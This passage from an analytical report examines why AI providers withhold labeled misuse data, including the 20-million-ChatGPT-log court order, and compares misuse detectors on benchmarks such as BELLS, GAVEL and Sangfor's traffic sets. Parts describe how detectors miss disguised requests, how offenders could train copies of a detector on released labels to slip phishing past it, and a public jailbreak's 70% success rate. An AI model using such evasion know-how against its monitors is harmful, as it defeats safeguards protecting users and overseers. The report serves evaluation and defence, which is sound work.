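But even these safeguards had small effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, failing to tell users about the collection lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points, leaving in personal details lowered it by 2, and not anonymizing the data lowered it by 1.4. In the statistical model's baseline scenario, which had every protection, a US hospital received anonymized conversations, without personal details, from users who had consented in advance. The estimated rating was still only 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50. The scenarios were hypothetical, and none had testing misuse detectors as its purpose. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect that users would make an exception for safety research.

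The best reply is that a provider can share data, or what it learns from the data, without publishing it. In its filing, OpenAI mentions an internal study of how people use ChatGPT, for which it de-identified a million messages and let nobody on the research team read them. But the copyright case in which OpenAI made the filing became a much larger test of whether outsiders could have access.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

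The New York Times, other news publishers and groups of authors are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later sought 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the 20 million are a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

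The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers would see. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search it for keywords and matching strings of words and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. Classifiers would provide statistics on the rest, so that nobody outside OpenAI had to read them. The publishers had estimated that the related conversations made up 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's plan in November and ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

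District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. As National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains, Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that three safeguards protected them: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order governing how the parties handle evidence. Stein also distinguished the case from a wiretap case, because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words. According to OpenAI, only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants could see the conversations, and the Times could not make the data public.

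The order gives only limited support for sharing data with researchers. Stein had to decide only whether Wang had made a clear error, not whether the order was the best solution, and found the rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The plaintiffs also had a legal right to relevant evidence, which a researcher testing a misuse detector does not have. And courts don't treat all chat logs alike. The Times had so far successfully resisted handing over logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, which it said contained protected journalistic material.

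Even so, a federal court weighed the privacy of a great many uninvolved people and decided that restricted access was acceptable. Matthew Sag, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, warned against over-dramatizing the order: "It's not about making those user conversations public." Sag said the purpose was to let the other side do some analysis. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* was much more skeptical that anonymization could keep the chats private.

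De-identification risked removing both too little and too much. OpenAI had told the court that its process would leave private information in the logs. But Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* that ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling", and the company had to redo them and remove less. Both complaints could be right, because software that deletes anything resembling a personal detail will remove harmless text and still miss a life story that identifies someone.

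In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymized conversations before the Times sued and had used them internally to study infringement of other authors' rights, according to Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026). This allegation comes from OpenAI's opponents in a lawsuit, but if it is true, OpenAI's complaints about the burden of preparing 20 million conversations deserve less weight.

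Experts for both sides eventually analyzed ChatGPT's outputs. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October filing in which OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. In November, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the judge had not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use. The public has therefore learned a number that OpenAI's opponents could dispute, without seeing the chats themselves. Nobody outside the providers has had a comparable opportunity to count the phishing emails in a random sample.

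The plan that Wang rejected would be even less suitable for measuring misuse. Software can find a copied article by matching its words, but a polite request for a phishing email has no fixed wording. A search for such requests is therefore a kind of detector, and its results would leave out the cases it failed to recognize. Finding those cases would mean reading unflagged, mostly innocent chats. That access would be the most useful for measuring recall, but it is also the hardest to justify to users.

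### Law

Data protection law turns some of these privacy concerns into legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts companies from reusing personal data for a new purpose and puts extra limits on data about criminal offenses. Real chats with fraud labels could fall under both rules. The regulation doesn't forbid all sharing, since it makes allowances for scientific research and doesn't cover truly anonymous data. But a provider would have trouble showing that a large set of chats was anonymous.

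Publishing chats conflicts more directly with promises to delete them. If a user deletes a chat, the provider can erase its own copy but not the copies that strangers have downloaded. Earlier in the copyright case, the court had ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations even when users deleted them. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds and later announced that it had restored users' ability to delete their chats. That ability is good for users, but it also means evidence of misuse can disappear before anyone labels it. For example, a scam victim might not come forward until months after the scammer has deleted the conversation.

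Providers do not keep some records long enough to share them. Nicholas notes that many chatbot companies offer certain business customers a zero-retention option, under which the company does not keep their data. OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect developers with such an agreement.

OpenAI also plans to let users encrypt their ChatGPT messages so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small team of human reviewers. The company's examples are threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats. If ordinary fraud didn't count as serious enough, OpenAI might have no human labels for it. Encryption would also prevent anyone from later checking a random sample of messages to see what the automated systems had missed.

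Contracts with businesses protect another large share of traffic. The 20 million conversations came only from consumers, not from ChatGPT's business and education plans or the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. For the API logs, the court had told the parties to rely on classifiers and other information that did not reveal content. Leaving out the API makes a sample much less useful for studying misuse, because someone who wants to generate thousands of scam messages would probably automate the work. Providers write their own contracts and could add a clause at renewal that allows vetted safety research. Some customers would refuse, particularly those that handle other people's secrets, such as banks and law firms.

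The law is strictest about child sexual abuse material. A provider cannot put such images in a public dataset or simply pass them to a university under a confidentiality agreement. Nicholas warns that researchers who end up holding this content face significant legal liability, as well as practical and ethical questions about how to handle and report it. US federal law has traditionally made no exception for research.

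The same ban limits red-teaming. To check whether a chatbot will write a phishing email, a tester can ask for one and delete the result. A tester who asked an image generator for sexual images of children would commit a serious crime if the safeguard failed. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to test whether models produce such images. This would address the legal risk to testers, but they would still need access to records of what users tried to do. A tester could find that a model refuses every test request and still not know how many real users had got past the safeguards.

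These laws mainly concern images. They don't necessarily prevent a provider from sharing the text of a conversation in which an adult asks how to win a child's trust, though the privacy of any real child it mentions would be a strong reason not to publish it.

### Security

Suppose a provider published 10,000 phishing conversations and marked which ones its detector had caught. A fraudster could look for what the missed ones had in common. A more skilled one could train a copy of the detector on the labels, then rewrite messages until the copy let them through. Offenders can already experiment on the real system, but they may lose an account with each failed attempt, and a copy would let them practice without that risk.

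People reuse methods that work. Nicholas reports that when WildChat's users tried a publicly available jailbreak prompt, it succeeded 70% of the time. WildChat's models are now old, and providers can block specific prompts they know about. The finding is therefore a good reason to fix a weakness before publishing it, but not to withhold it permanently.

Some records are dangerous to release because of their content, even if they reveal nothing about the detector. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the transcript is just as dangerous in a published dataset. Delaying release by two years would not help much, because the instructions would still work. The provider could publish the user's questions without the answers, but an expert's questions may reveal part of a method.

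The case for secrecy therefore differs a lot between kinds of misuse:

| Kind of misuse | What a release could give away | Would a delay help? | Would a partial release help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and other fraud | Wording and account behavior that the detector misses | Yes, once the provider has updated the detector | Yes, if it omits how investigators linked the accounts |
| Hacking | Working attack code and gaps in detection | Often, once software makers have fixed the flaws | Yes, if it omits the code |
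| Biological and chemical weapons | Instructions that remain dangerous | Very little | Somewhat, if it omits the answers |
| Hate and harassment | Ways to phrase abuse that the detector misses | Yes, but the risk is already small | Rarely needed for security |

Delaying release makes conversations less useful for testing current safeguards, but outsiders could still use them to check past claims. If a provider announced in spring that its detector caught 95% of phishing, researchers could test that detector a year later on records from the same spring. The result would come too late to protect anyone from that version's failures, but it would show how far to trust the provider's next announcement.

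Releasing only part of the data can make the labels harder to verify. If a provider's decision to ban an account depended on a shared payment card, and it withholds that information to protect its methods, outsiders can measure how often a detector agrees with the provider's investigators, but not whether the investigators were right.

Copies of sensitive data can also leak. OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organizations in the world, with adversaries that include organized criminals and state intelligence services. A university department is unlikely to have defenses comparable to OpenAI's. AI companies don't always protect their data well either. Tran and colleagues mention that WotNot, a chatbot provider, accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024 through an unprotected cloud system. The risk of leaks is a strong reason not to send copies to dozens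 of research groups, but a much weaker reason not to let a few researchers work on the provider's own computers.

### Commercial interests

OpenAI's public arguments are about its users, their security and the law. Most of the evidence for commercial motives comes from outsiders, who have to infer them.

Of these motives, keeping chat logs from competitors is the easiest to document. Vicuna, the main model in LMSYS-Chat-1M, was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Nicholas reports that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance and cost $300 to train, though the Vicuna team made this comparison with ChatGPT and used GPT-4 as the judge. A provider therefore has good reason not to give away millions of high-quality answers.

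A misuse test set would be poor training data for a general chatbot because it would be small and many of the answers would be refusals. Competitors would gain more by using the labels to improve their own detectors. OpenAI's 2022 experiment, in which labeled production text greatly improved a detector, suggests that such labels are valuable. A company that paid for them might reasonably not want to give them to competitors, although everyone else would benefit if it did.

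Releasing misuse data poses a greater risk to a provider's reputation than releasing ordinary chats. As Nicholas points out, researchers might find that people use a product in harmful ways, or that it doesn't work as well as the company promises. In a misuse dataset, every case is evidence of an attempt to cause harm, and some show the safeguards failing. A provider that released its cases alone would look worse than competitors that released nothing. The provider with the best detection might get the worst press coverage, because it would find the most misuse. The problem would be much smaller if all the large providers had to release comparable data at the same time.

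Labels could also increase a company's legal liability, because they record what it knew. If a reviewer marks an account as a likely scammer and the company waits three weeks to ban it, anyone the scammer defrauded in the meantime could use that record in a lawsuit against the company. Sag told Bloomberg Government that similar demands for chat logs would "absolutely" follow in lawsuits over chatbots' outputs, such as those accusing Character.AI and Google of psychologically abusing teenagers. A court can still order a company to produce logs it has withheld from researchers, but withholding them makes victims less likely to learn that they have a case. Companies are unlikely to give this as a reason for secrecy, so it is difficult to know how much it matters.

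Critics say that companies generally control who may study them. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can therefore favor research that fits their priorities or is less commercially threatening. They also found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Their evidence came from public documents and from interviews with researchers, who want more access. It shows developers' power to select convenient research more clearly than it shows their reasons. The finding on usage trends is also out of date, since OpenAI published its study of a million ChatGPT messages in 2025.

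Privacy can be both a sincere and a convenient reason for withholding data, and these motives are easier to tell apart when the withheld information would not expose anyone. OpenAI, for example, left production results out of its June 2026 document on its moderation model. An overall precision or recall figure would not identify any user or contain dangerous instructions. It might give offenders a rough idea of their chances of being caught, and outsiders might misread it without knowing how OpenAI had built the test. Those are fairly weak reasons to withhold it, so commercial caution seems likely to be part of the explanation.

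### What the reasons rule out

Very few of these reasons rule out all sharing. The ban on possessing child sexual abuse material comes closest, since a provider can share the images only with bodies that have legal authority to handle them. Nobody can share conversations that the provider has deleted or never stored. Providers arguably can't share working instructions for biological weapons either, except with a few government experts who have security clearance.

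Most of the other reasons rule out only open publication. Privacy, the most important of them, is a decisive argument against publishing flagged chats, but the New York court accepted restricted access to a random sample of 20 million conversations. Data protection law and the risk of helping offenders also leave room for some controlled access, and CDT has proposed several forms of it. Sharing business customers' data would first require new contract terms and the customers' agreement.

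Withholding labeled data to protect a provider's reputation and limit its liability mainly benefits the provider. Withholding it from competitors does too, though less clearly, because a provider might pay for fewer labels if its rivals could use them. These interests may explain why providers don't volunteer more data, but they are poor reasons for the public to accept the secrecy. They are also the main obstacles to publishing simple totals, such as how many cases of misuse reviewers found in a random sample of unflagged conversations. The provider's staff would have to read that sample, which intrudes on users' privacy, but publishing the total would add almost no further intrusion.

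## How well do written, generated and staged test sets stand in for real misuse?

Because providers share so little labeled misuse, researchers who want to test a detector usually build a proxy dataset, a test set of written, generated or staged misuse. They know from the start which cases are meant to be harmful, and they can publish the dataset without exposing anyone's conversations. It is much harder to tell whether a detector that does well on a proxy dataset would also do well on real misuse, since a direct comparison requires the labeled real cases that researchers lack. A few studies have made partial comparisons, with mixed results.

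### Prompts, generated conversations and contests

The simplest proxy is a list of harmful requests that researchers write or collect. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes several well-known lists. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, and its makers used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. SORRY-Bench has 450 unsafe instructions in 45 categories and tests whether models refuse them, including after 20 kinds of rewording.

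These lists are cheap to run, and everyone can repeat the same test. They can also include as many prompts on a rare but serious subject as on a common one. Most of the prompts are blunt, which makes them easy to label but unlike much real misuse. For example, one prompt in Mariaccia and colleagues' own set asks how to track a person's location secretly and without consent, while a real stalker might claim to have lost a phone. The lists also don't include accounts or ordinary traffic. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can spread misuse over many requests that each look harmless.

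Researchers can describe a kind of misuse and have a language model write the user's side of a conversation, the chatbot's side or both. Often another model then checks the result. This method can produce thousands of long conversations, along with harmless ones on the same subjects. Public collections of real chats don't contain harmful and harmless conversations that match as closely. The drawback is that every generated conversation relies on a model's imitation of how a criminal talks.

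In a red-teaming contest, people try to make a model break its rules, and the organizers keep the transcripts. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, for example, visitors competed for points by attacking chatbots from several companies. Contest transcripts show how people change their approach when a safeguard stops them, which a fixed list of prompts cannot show.

Contestants pursue goals that the organizers chose, with no victim in mind and no account to lose. Their attempts are not strictly misuse, because the organizers invited them. Contestants score points for getting past the safeguard, so the records will contain many ingenious attacks and very little of the routine work of fraud, such as the fortieth version of the same scam message. The records are therefore better for testing whether a detector withstands determined attack than for estimating how much everyday fraud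 it catches.

### What BELLS measured

Mariaccia and colleagues built BELLS, one of the broadest tests of detectors. It starts from 990 prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, including fraud, hacking and privacy, with 30 prompts each. Most of the 990 prompts come from earlier public datasets. GPT-4 labeled the prompts, then two AI safety experts reviewed the labels and had to agree on every borderline or harmful case. The team also made more than 5,000 altered versions, using three families of techniques for disguising a request.

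The team ran the test in January and February 2025 on five specialized detectors and six general models. The general models received only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

| System | Kind | Harmful prompts caught | Altered harmful prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | General model | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
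| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Specialized detector | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialized detector | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialized detector | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
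| LangKit | Specialized detector | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialized detector | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

(The paper's main table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The order here agrees with its separate results by category.)

All six general models scored higher overall than any specialized detector. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends mostly on a model's general abilities. NeMo, the best specialized detector, itself relies on a general model, GPT-3.5.

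LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly look for disguised requests, so their near-zero results on undisguised ones aren't surprising. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to deal with both. That is a good reason for a company not to rely on either product alone, but LLM Guard's 0.2% result reflects what the product is meant to catch as much as how well it works.

GPT-4's first place is also a little doubtful. GPT-4 helped label the data, which the team acknowledges may have given it a slight advantage, and its lead over Grok 2 is within the margin of error.

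The false positive rates come from easy cases, such as a benign prompt asking whether the chatbot has heard of the word "schadenfreude". The 330 borderline prompts do not count toward the false positive rate because people disagree about how a detector should treat them. A security trainer who needs a fake phishing email would belong in that excluded group, as would many of the legitimate users whom a real detector flags.

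The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the prompts are harmful. At GPT-4's recall and false positive rate, about 98% of its flags would be correct if half the prompts were harmful, but only about 37% would be if 1% were harmful. BELLS is therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how any of them would perform in service.

Even the recall figures depend on whose rules the labels follow. GPT-4 caught 29 of the 30 fraud prompts but only 9 of the 30 "expert advice" prompts. No system caught even half of the expert advice prompts, while several caught every prompt about weapons of mass destruction. The most likely reason is that the detectors and the labels follow different rules about when asking a chatbot for professional advice is harmful.

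BELLS also tested whether models answer prompts they recognize as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had separately identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A test of refusals, like SORRY-Bench, can therefore produce very different results from a test of detection, even with the same model and prompts.

The study's biggest gap is its choice of systems. Mariaccia and colleagues state that they had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitoring, and that no public evaluation of it existed. They wanted to test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company had reported to perform well, but these were not publicly accessible. The results cover products that anyone can buy or download, and all the general models in the table are now well out of date. We can learn almost nothing from them about the detectors that currently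 protect ChatGPT or Claude.

### A fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

Detectors may also do well on public prompts because they were trained on those prompts. Test sets that anyone can download tend to end up in training data, which is called contamination. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector from the Chinese security company Sangfor whose training data included samples from public safety benchmarks, and it cites HarmBench and ToxicChat among them. Training on such data is reasonable, but a good score on either benchmark would then mean very little for that detector.

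*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available detectors for signs of this problem, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best detector overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

These figures are accuracy, the share of all prompts that a detector classifies correctly, and not recall. That matters because the two groups have different mixtures. More than a third of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that lets nearly everything through will look much better on the public group, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. Young's totals allow a rough correction:

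| Detector | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | About 33% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

(The ranges allow for not knowing how many of the ten benign new prompts each detector got right.)

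After the correction, LlamaGuard's apparent fall of 26 points almost disappears. LlamaGuard missed most harmful prompts, whether old or new. Qwen3Guard's fall hardly changes, so something else must explain it.

The small sample can't be that explanation. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the 145 new prompts, which puts the top of the range at only 42%. But the sample is too small to show much about particular kinds of prompt, because several of the new categories have just ten prompts each.

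A more plausible explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Young wrote them to probe for weaknesses, and acknowledges that this may have favored styles expected to succeed. Many sound like ordinary professional requests. In one published example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. The labelers agreed closely on the new prompts, but a real supplier could ask the same question, and it isn't obvious that a detector should block it.

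The public prompts also vary a lot in difficulty. Across all ten detectors, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of plainly worded requests. It was 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreak prompts, and 77% to 97% on the five kinds of new prompt that Young lists. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing subtle prompts with a group that includes many obvious ones.

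Contamination could still account for some of it. Qwen3Guard did far better than LlamaGuard on the public prompts but only slightly better on the new ones, as one would expect if it had learned the public prompts or very similar ones. But the same pattern would appear if Qwen3Guard were simply good at recognizing explicit requests, and Young says the study can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty. A lower score on the new prompts would then suggest memorization, because a detector that merely struggles with subtle requests would do about equally well on both sets.

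The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a detector. Criminals will not restrict themselves to the wording in public datasets, so Qwen3Guard's 91.0% was a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar requests. Keeping test prompts private helps, and Mariaccia and colleagues do this with most of BELLS, but others then have to ask for access before they can check the labels.

Young's study has the same gap as BELLS. It left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation detector and Anthropic's classifiers, because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

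### When models write the misuse

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of how to build a generated test set. GAVEL is a detector that applies rules to a model's activations. Its phishing rule, for instance, requires signs that the model is both creating content and telling someone to click a link or hand over information.

To test the detector, the team chose nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and three kinds of scam based on real cases. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and GPT-5 validated them. Each conversation has between 7 and 18 exchanges, because some misuse becomes visible only gradually. Each kind of misuse has 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The team set aside 50 of the 150 harmful conversations for adjusting the detector. The harmless counterparts of the racist conversations,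 for example, include questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups.

This design fixes some of the problems with lists of prompts. The conversations are long, and the harmless ones are a better test of false alarms than small talk. The set also covers misuse that the labels in the public chat datasets mostly miss. OpenAI's moderation detector, which supplied many of those labels, did no better than chance on any of the three kinds of scam, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 did well on all three. Someone comparing the two on offensive language alone could easily have missed that difference.

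GAVEL itself had a false positive rate close to zero on the harmless generated conversations. On UltraChat, a separate collection of general conversations, it was 8.8%, or about one conversation in eleven. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since the generated conversations were supposed to be the difficult ones. (On a third collection, of everyday dialogues, the rate was only 0.8%.)

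One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the detector's training examples and the test conversations. A detector can learn a model's writing style along with the subject, and the style helps only when the same model writes the test. UltraChat was also generated by a language model, so the 8.8% doesn't show how GAVEL would perform on real people's conversations. It does show that a near-zero rate on one generated set need not carry over even to another generated set.

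Having a second model check the conversations solves only part of the problem. GPT-5 can throw out a phishing conversation written by GPT-4.1 in which nobody asks for anything harmful, but this check doesn't show which kinds of phishing are missing. It may also remove the most useful cases. If the user could be either a criminal or a security trainer, the conversation is a poor example of both phishing and harmless use, so a careful validator might remove it from both groups. That leaves misuse that one model generated and another recognized, which a detector built on similar models should catch relatively easily. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also come from the same company, so they are more likely to miss the same kinds of misuse.

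*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) provides some evidence of how far a language model's verdict on test data can be trusted. Its dataset, MTAG-Bench, consists mostly of generated conversations. Many are harmless, and in the rest a chatbot is supposed to have gone along with a harmful request. For some of the harmful ones, the team replaced part of the user's text with something neutral and reran the conversation, which made the chatbot's answers much safer. For the others, the team had only language models' verdicts. Two people then judged the 182 test-set conversations labeled unsafe, without seeing the labels. Both judged the outcome unsafe in 84.2% of the conversations that the replay supported, but in only 41.9% of those that rested on models' verdicts alone.

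That second figure is a little strict, because it counts a conversation as confirmed only if both people agreed. The judging models were also much smaller than GPT-5, so GAVEL's labels may well be better. The question was also whether the chatbot had behaved unsafely, not whether the user intended harm. Even so, a test set in which people would dispute more than half of the model-approved cases could seriously mislead anyone who used it to measure recall.

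Subramanian and colleagues say generated data can't reproduce the full range of real use, including natural ambiguity, long sessions and changes in a service over time. They want future versions to include real logs of safeguard failures, with privacy protections.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

A test can also use a model to simulate the user and talk to the system under test in real time. Several teams have compared such simulated users with real ones. They all studied legitimate tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about misuse, but they could recruit people to do the same tasks, which misuse researchers usually can't.

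The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

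Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often agents succeed with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) grouped tasks by how often agents succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where agents never succeeded in simulation, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore wouldn't correct the simulated results.

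*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often followed security advice more strictly than people do. In one test, real users had disclosed more about themselves when they had explicit control over their information, but some simulations showed the opposite. The researchers consider simulations useful for thinking up possible failures, but not accurate enough to estimate how common a behavior is.

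If models imitate criminals the same way they imitate customers, a simulated fraudster will state a purpose clearly, answer the chatbot's questions and stay on the subject. Real fraudsters probably leave out the purpose, paste in fragments of earlier work and give up halfway. I expect this difference makes simulated fraud easier to detect, but this is a guess. Real offenders may also be careless in ways that simulations don't reproduce, and some presumably ask directly for what they want.

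### Real traffic against public benchmarks

Ming and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested the same detectors on cases from a working service and on public benchmarks. Sangfor's detector screens requests to its business customers' AI systems. Between April and June 2026, the company collected cases the detector had got wrong and used them to build separate test sets for six new threats. Three are ways of disguising a request, and the others are gambling, dangerous safety advice and false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The six public benchmarks include OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset.

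The paper reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with 100 as a perfect result. Averaging its figures gives the following picture:

| Detector | Six traffic sets | Traffic sets without territorial claims | Six public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 72.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 66.2 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 46.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.0 | 38.4 | 70.2 |
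| Sangfor, March 2026 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 85.3 |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 97.9 | 97.7 | 86.8 |

Every detector except the updated Sangfor one did worse on the traffic. The territorial claims exaggerate the difference, since they reflect the rules of one jurisdiction and Google and Meta have no particular reason to build detectors that flag them. Without them, the gap shrinks to 3 points for YuFeng-XGuard but is still 32 for ShieldGemma. Much of the traffic is in Chinese, and Ming and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard to their focus on English.

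Sangfor's choice of cases also lowers the scores. The sets contain harmful requests that its detector had let through and legitimate ones that it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases that staff wrote. This is not a random sample, so the 58.3 is weak evidence of how the March version performed on an ordinary day. The selection is less unfair to the other companies' detectors, which weren't used to choose the cases, but they too faced unusually difficult ones.

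The eight open detectors in the study rank in nearly the same order on the public benchmarks as on the traffic. This is weak evidence because there are so few detectors and several come from the same families, but it suggests that a benchmark can help a buyer avoid the worst products even if it overstates how good the best ones are.

The benchmarks were much less useful for tracking one detector over time. Sangfor's average score rose by almost 40 points on the traffic sets in six updates, but by only 1.5 points on the public benchmarks.

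Generated data played a large part in that improvement. For each threat, Sangfor's staff supplied at least 30 examples, which they kept out of the test sets, and language models produced about 4,000 training cases from them. Generated cases can evidently be good training material when they start from failures that someone has observed. It is less clear that they would have helped without known failures to imitate. Sangfor also chose the threats, labeled the cases and trained the detector, so the 97.9 is not an independent result.

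Staged misuse can be harder to detect than real misuse. For each of the three disguises, Ming and colleagues also built a test set from a published research attack. On one disguise, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93.4 on Sangfor's traffic but 61.1 on the research version, which implies that it caught at least 87% of the harmful requests from the traffic and about 44% of the staged ones. Researchers who design an attack to defeat detectors may disguise requests better than most people who use the same idea in practice.

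According to the paper, Sangfor's traffic sets and the three research versions are public, so outsiders can test other detectors on them, which they can't do with the production data that OpenAI withheld in 2022. The six sets contain 5,231 harmful and 4,288 benign cases, although the one on dangerous safety advice has only 184 in total. Each case is a single request or exchange, without the account history that would help to identify a fraudster. Because Sangfor selected the cases from its detector's known mistakes, nobody can use them to work out how much misuse its customers face or what share of it the detector catches.

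## What do transparency and threat reports reveal, and what do they leave out?

Providers publish some information about real misuse. Transparency reports give enforcement counts for a period, such as bans, appeals and reports to authorities. Threat reports describe selected cases that the provider found and stopped. Unlike proxy datasets, both are based on what real users did. But companies write them to inform the public and other defenders, not to help anyone measure how well a detector works. The numbers can support more or fewer conclusions than one might expect.

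### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes its counts every six months. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and the latest figures, in Anthropic (2026), run to the end of June 2026. The last three columns below are ratios calculated from the first three.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
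|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns gives the share of bans that were wrong. In the latest period, 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, or 10.6%, but this probably exaggerates the share of wrongful bans because the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. Someone who did nothing wrong has a good reason to appeal, while a scammer with spare accounts can just switch to another.

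Dividing the same 42,000 by all 11.4 million bans gives 0.37%. This would be the share of wrongful bans only if everyone who didn't appeal had deserved the ban and Anthropic's reviewers had rejected no valid appeals, and neither is likely. The published figures are consistent with 1.2 million wrongful bans, if the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, and with about 158,000, or 1.4%, if they were wrongly banned a tenth as often.

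The 0.37% is still useful as a minimum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, makes this argument about content moderation in general. The company itself has conceded that each overturned decision was a mistake, so the true number of mistakes can't be lower, whoever chose to appeal. It could be much higher if the people who appealed were unrepresentative.

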